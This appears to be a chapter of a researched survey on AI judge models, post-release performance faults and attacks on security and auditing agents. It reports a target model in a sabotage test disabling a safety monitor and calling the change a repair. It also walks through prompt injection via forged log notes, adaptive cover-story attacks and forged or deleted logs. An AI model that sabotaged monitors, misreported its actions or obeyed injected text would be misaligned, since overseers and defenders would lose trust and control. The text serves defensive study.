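*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool for measuring behaviour that software tests can't easily capture, such as how often a model flatters users. Like the evaluation-building agent that Anthropic tested in July 2025, it starts from a behaviour that a researcher names. One agent works out what the behaviour involves, another invents scenarios, and a third plays the user and supplies any tool results. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score 7 or more.

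Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still have a correlation of 1, but Bloom would count too many transcripts as showing the behaviour. The researchers therefore also checked low, middle and high scores separately, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often at the extremes. They had refined the judge's instructions using these two Claude models, which probably improved the models' results.

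Bloom also distinguished nine out of ten models instructed to show a quirk from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. The results depended heavily on which agent played the user. When the quirk was growing enthusiasm over a conversation, the quirky model scored only one point above the ordinary one with GPT-5 as the user, compared with about six points with other agents.

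### Known errors of judge models

Judge models are sensitive to the order in which they read two answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and collected about 541,000 judgements. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Newer models were not always less biased, since GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points.

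The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order reversed and discard verdicts that change. Asking again in the same order doesn't help, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both highly consistent when they repeated a judgement, so they would repeat the same error. A judge's stated confidence is not a safe guide either. BenchGuard attaches a confidence score to each finding, but Tu and colleagues warn that these scores are not calibrated.

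Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually made the right choice when the longer answer was more complete. A tester can check a particular judge by adding filler to some answers and seeing whether their scores rise.

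Judges also tend to favour their own answers, but much of this preference is deserved or has another cause. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those were better. Harmful self-preference occurred mainly when the judge had itself got the task wrong, and it was less common when the judge reasoned at length before its verdict.

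*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced a judge model's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and judges often chose that one too. On average, their uncertainty about the task explained 89.6% of what earlier studies had measured as self-preference. Using a judge that can do the task may therefore help more than using one from another company.

Agreement with people, like accuracy in alert triage, can look high simply because most cases are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

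κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that labels everything harmless has a kappa of zero. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Part of the gap between the two figures seems to come from ties, which the agreement figure excludes. If there were no ties and the two verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

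A judge model's good result on one test also does not reliably predict its result on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. An auditor should therefore test a judge against human labels on the same kind of material the judge will grade.

### What a program can confirm

Some of an agent's findings can be checked without trusting its opinion, but usually only in part.

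| Finding | What a program can confirm | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reject a correct answer | The answer fails, and passes after a small change of name or format | Whether the answer was correct, and whether the description gave enough information |
| The model saw the answer in training | Its words match the published repair | Whether that knowledge helped it pass |
| The agent took a shortcut | The log contains the command or web address it used | Whether the rules allowed it |
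| The scaffold caused the failure | The run succeeds once the missing tool is there | Whether real users would have that tool |
| The model flattered the user | Almost nothing | Whether the reply was flattery or deserved praise |

ABA's main figure of 25.7% depends mostly on judgement, because the agent in that audit read the tasks without seeing any attempts at them. Bloom's scores depend almost entirely on judgement. When a model recites a repair word for word, however, anyone can compare its output with the original.

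Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that if models are used to check tests of models, the models doing the checking need to be checked too. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. This is convincing when a judge model has to find out whether an agent opened a file of answers, but less convincing when it has to decide whether a difficult fix is correct, because judges make more mistakes on tasks they cannot do themselves.

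### Performance after release

An accurate benchmark score can still go out of date, because the company running a model may change the software or machines it runs on. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made Claude's responses worse for several weeks, while the company's evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting.

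The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others.

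Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other, a hidden bug in the software that prepares the model's code for Google's chips, sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word. Anthropic had fixed or reversed most of the changes by mid-September.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy tests. Noise can hide a fault, as a rough calculation shows. If a model normally solves 80% of tasks and misdirection halves its success on 0.8% of requests, its score would drop to 79.7%. Chance alone typically moves a score on 500 tasks by almost two points, and detecting the drop reliably would take more than 100,000 attempts.

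Users noticed because the harm was concentrated on some of them. But their complaints described different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic didn't connect a surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which a simple program can run on every answer.

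Customers have even less information. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's parameters without notice while keeping its name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies, could by default send two requests for the same model to copies compressed by different amounts. Such a change is one possible cause of the GPT-5.6 models' later drop on the Splunk exercise.

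An agent can help find the reason for such a drop. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes one that compares the scores of two model versions, finds the tasks on which the newer one got worse, and reads the failed transcripts. The agent's report cites the runs behind each claim, so an engineer can check it. Such an agent could have grouped the failures from Anthropic's misdirected requests by server, but only if the logs recorded which server had answered and the company's privacy rules let the agent read the logs.

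## Attacks on security agents and auditing agents

Attackers write much of what a security agent reads. They choose the wording of a phishing email, the name of a malicious file and the comments in a program, and they can put text into many fields that a server logs. An agent may mistake this text for instructions (prompt injection) or believe a false explanation in it. Attackers can also delete or forge the records that an agent searches.

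### From a log entry to a wrong dismissal

Suppose an intruder is testing a company's website for weaknesses. Each request includes a short text that identifies the visitor's software, and the web server copies that text into its log. The intruder replaces this text with a false claim that the requests are part of an approved security test.

The requests match a detection rule, and an AI agent picks up the alert. The agent retrieves the log entries, and its software places them in the same prompt as the SOC's instructions. The model mistakes the note for a comment from the security team. It searches for other suspicious activity from the same address, finds none because the intruder has only just started, and dismisses the alert as an approved test. An analyst who glances at the closed alert sees a plausible reason for the dismissal.

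The intruder needed no access to the company's systems. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the attack itself delivers the text, because a SOC deliberately logs suspicious requests. The note is also hard to reject on sight because many alerts do have innocent explanations, like the scheduled scan at the European SOC.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older problem in databases, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next word from everything in its prompt. David C therefore thinks prompt injection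 may never be fully fixed, and advises organisations to limit the damage it can do.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Copilot is a deployed office assistant, whereas the success rates below for security work come from experiments.

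### How often injected text works

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on invented log entries. The model had no tools, so the study tested how it reads logs, not how a full agent investigates. It had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. For each combination of task, attack and defence, they added text to one field in each of 120 malicious entries. An attack succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, omitted or played down the malicious activity in its summary, or advised doing nothing.

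Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, and orders disguised as encoded data failed at every task. False claims of authority and imitations of the log's formatting often worked. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack in each case.

| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
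| Marking the log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest defence, the fixed set of answers, cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes the two kinds of text that rarely worked, and an attacker would use the kinds that did. For classification, the fixed answers left the model more vulnerable than marking alone did.

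Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. The model omitted the attack or softened the description but hardly ever called the entry harmless, so a check for wrong verdicts would miss nearly all of the corrupted summaries. This is a problem for SOCs because the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* rated summaries among the uses already feasible.

Newer models resist crude prompt injection better. When Canale added fixed instructions to fields that an attacker could write to, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dismissed one attack because of the added text, and Gemini 4 dismissed none.

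### Attackers who adapt

Canale then had another model play an attacker who could revise the text but saw only the verdict after each attempt. The model wrote in fields that an intruder would control, such as a program's command line or the reason given for using special access.

The attack texts that worked used cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance, rather than commands. Canale had told the triage models to treat every field as untrusted data, but they could still use a false explanation in a field as evidence.

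Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks when the attacker had added no text. With added text, the attacker got 22% of the other 27 closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed the alerts for 4 of 28 attacks without added text. The attacker got 17% of the remaining 24 closed on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate. When Canale let the models close only low-risk alerts, and only with high confidence, the final rates fell from 56% to 30% for Flash-Lite and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4.

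In Canale's complete design, which also sends the riskiest alerts straight to an analyst, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. With only seven attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 35%. The attacker was a small model with a limited budget, so a skilled person might do better. But a real intruder would seldom see the agent's verdict.

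Other defences have failed against persistent attackers, as the filter did in Gray Swan's tests of Claude models. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, cites research in which adaptive attacks bypassed several defences.

An agent can catch a cover story more easily if it can check the story against a record the attacker cannot edit. In the website example, the agent could have looked for the supposed test in the security team's schedule. This works only if people keep the schedule complete. Otherwise the agent will escalate genuine tests, or analysts will get used to approving tests that nobody recorded.

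### Deleted and forged logs

An intruder could mislead an agent by deleting the right records, without writing anything. The agents in ALERT-BENCH usually dismissed an attack when their searches found nothing, and a deleted record produces the same empty result as an event that never happened.

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for investigating attacks when logs are missing. It reconstructs an attack as a chain of steps, such as one program starting another that then opens a connection. A language model proposes each missing step, and an ordinary program looks for supporting evidence in records from a different source. For example, if the intruder has wiped a machine's event log, network traffic records may still show the connection.

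A step without support adds to a running total of doubt, and adds more if it resembles no known attack or its timing is unusual. When the total passes a limit, the agent stops and reports that it has too little evidence. To set the limit, the researchers removed single events from harmless records and measured how much doubt the agent accumulated while restoring them.

HunterAgent was tested against other methods on a public recording of 11 staged attacks on Windows computers, with 30% of the logs suppressed. It found 81.5% of the attack steps with a precision of 90.4%. A ReAct agent with the same model, GPT-4o, and equivalent search tools found 77.6%, but more than half of the steps it reported were false. About 62% of its chains of steps contained something impossible, such as a program running before it had been saved to disk, compared with 7% for HunterAgent. An older program that follows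 fixed rules was almost never wrong but found only a fifth of the steps.

The researchers then varied how much of the log was missing.

| Logs missing | Attack steps found | Precision | Investigations that ran out of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.4% | 93.1% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 90.4% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 59.8% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 27.3% | 84.0% | 95.7% |

Deleting logs still hides most of the attack. But when the agent reports that it cannot continue, the SOC has a reason to have a person investigate, which it would not have after a confident false report.

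Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how HunterAgent works. Adding forged network records equal to 5% of a day's traffic records lowered its precision to 81.7% and doubled the share of impossible chains to 14.6%. Silently dropping half of the program-start records cut recall to 47.2%. The researchers say this does not increase the number of impossible chains, but their table shows a share of 14.7%, about the same as with the forgeries. Combining the forgeries with a milder version of the record-dropping attack lowered precision to 76.1%.

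These results assume that at least one useful source of records survives outside the attacker's control. An intruder who controls the core of the operating system may be able to erase all the records on a machine, in which case HunterAgent can only stop. A SOC can make deletion harder by copying logs to a separate system as soon as they are written. The results also cover only attacks on the program that checks the evidence, not attempts to inject instructions into the language model.

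### When the target model writes the evidence

In an audit, the target model writes much of what the auditing agent and the judge read. It could describe bad behaviour as harmless, or produce text that the judge mistakes for an instruction about scoring. It can also mislead without intending to deceive, as when false confessions misled the auditing agent in AuditBench.

In Anthropic's saboteur test, the target model disabled a safety monitor and described the change as a repair. A judge that trusted this description would have missed the sabotage. An auditor should therefore have the judge compare the target's account with the commands it ran and the files it changed.

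The experiments on logs are only indirect evidence about judges, but if injected text corrupts summaries more easily than verdicts, an audit that condenses hundreds of transcripts into summaries may be more vulnerable than one that scores each transcript. An auditor could measure this vulnerability by adding excuses or false instructions to transcripts with known faults and checking whether the scores change.

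### What each defence costs

David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, because an attacker whose injection succeeds can do anything the agent's tools allow. Read-only tools, like those of the university SOC's agent, stop a misled agent from changing anything, but a person then has to carry out every response. Read-only tools can still leak information. If an agent can open any web address, injected text might cause it to put confidential data into the address, which would send the data to the attacker.

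Restricting an agent to fixed functions with checked arguments further limits what injected text can do. A lookup function might accept only a valid network address and send it only to approved services, so that injected text cannot turn the lookup into another command. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent for investigating intrusions, extends the idea to logs. It assumes that attackers wrote part of them, an assumption it calls unusual in the field, and applies fixed checks when building the model's prompt. Fixed functions also make an agent less flexible, and one limited to the searches its designers foresaw loses part of its advantage over a playbook.

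Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. David C relays a stricter version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's. Taken literally, this rule means that an agent that has read an anonymous visitor's text should not be able to close an alert about that visitor. That would rule out much automatic triage, so a SOC that lets an agent dismiss alerts accepts a risk the rule would avoid.

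Another defence uses one agent to read and another to act. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies, recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". This helps little if the reader passes on a free-text summary that repeats the attacker's false claims. Limiting the reader's output to a few fixed fields, such as a machine's name and the numbers of the relevant log entries, gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the second agent. However, such a reader also discards details the second agent might need, and it can still pass on a wrong verdict.

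Human approval takes time, and it works only if the person examines the evidence. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often accepted the agent's wrong clearances. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Its guidance also includes an invented case that shows why an agent should not be able to alter logs. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install one and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Protected logs let investigators reconstruct an attack, though they do not prevent it. They can also give early warning. David C expects attackers to need several tries, and failed tool calls may reveal the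 first ones. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs can be so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract.

### Advising and acting

A misled agent that only advises can hide an attack or waste an analyst's time, but one that can isolate machines or close accounts can also do damage directly. An attacker who forged signs of an intrusion might get it to cut off a company's main server or lock out its administrators, without breaking into the server or their accounts.

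Canale's simulation gives some idea of what automatic action gains and loses.

| | Automatic containment | A person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

The automatic system was three times as fast but succeeded in containing about half as many attacks. Two of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity that resembled an attack. Attacks were also far more common than in a real company, at about 49 a day among 200 people. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity still triggered two actions a day, more than nine in ten automatic actions would be mistakes.

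Whether to act without waiting for a person depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *D* the damage that acting immediately would prevent, and *H* the harm of interrupting harmless activity. Acting at once is worthwhile if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* ÷ (*D* + *H*)

Suppose waiting for a person would allow $5,000 of damage. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $200, the agent should act when the chance of an attack is above about 4%. If isolating the server that takes customers' orders by mistake costs $50,000, the agent should wait unless the chance is above 91%. An attacker who can forge evidence can push the agent's estimate of that chance over either threshold, so the SOC also needs to limit the harm any one action can do. Canale similarly concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence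 is high and a mistake would affect little.

Such limits are not yet standard. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers published up to March 2026 and concluded that researchers had built agents that could act, but had not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

### Official guidance

Six agencies, including the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and increase their autonomy in stages. It also says that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the case to a person. An agent that drafts reports for an analyst to check fits this advice more easily than one that dismisses alerts on its own.

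The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also tell organisations to align their controls on agents with existing frameworks, such as the zero trust guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. This addresses the weakness in another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, in which an agent keeps using permissions that nobody has checked since it started.

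Other guidance is more encouraging about AI in security work. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), written with the Australian, British and Canadian agencies, covers the use of AI from detecting attacks to recovering from them, with human oversight throughout. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends automated triage and response for logs from internet-facing services, as long as the response actions are pre-approved and narrowly scoped. This is compatible with the caution about agents, because a SOC could let an agent isolate an employee's laptop under conditions people have set in advance without giving it general authority to choose a response.

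The UK's NCSC added interim advice in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should name who is responsible for an agent's operations, monitor higher-risk activity in real time, and be able to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access. Halting a SOC's agent returns its alerts to the analysts, so the SOC needs enough people who can still triage without it.
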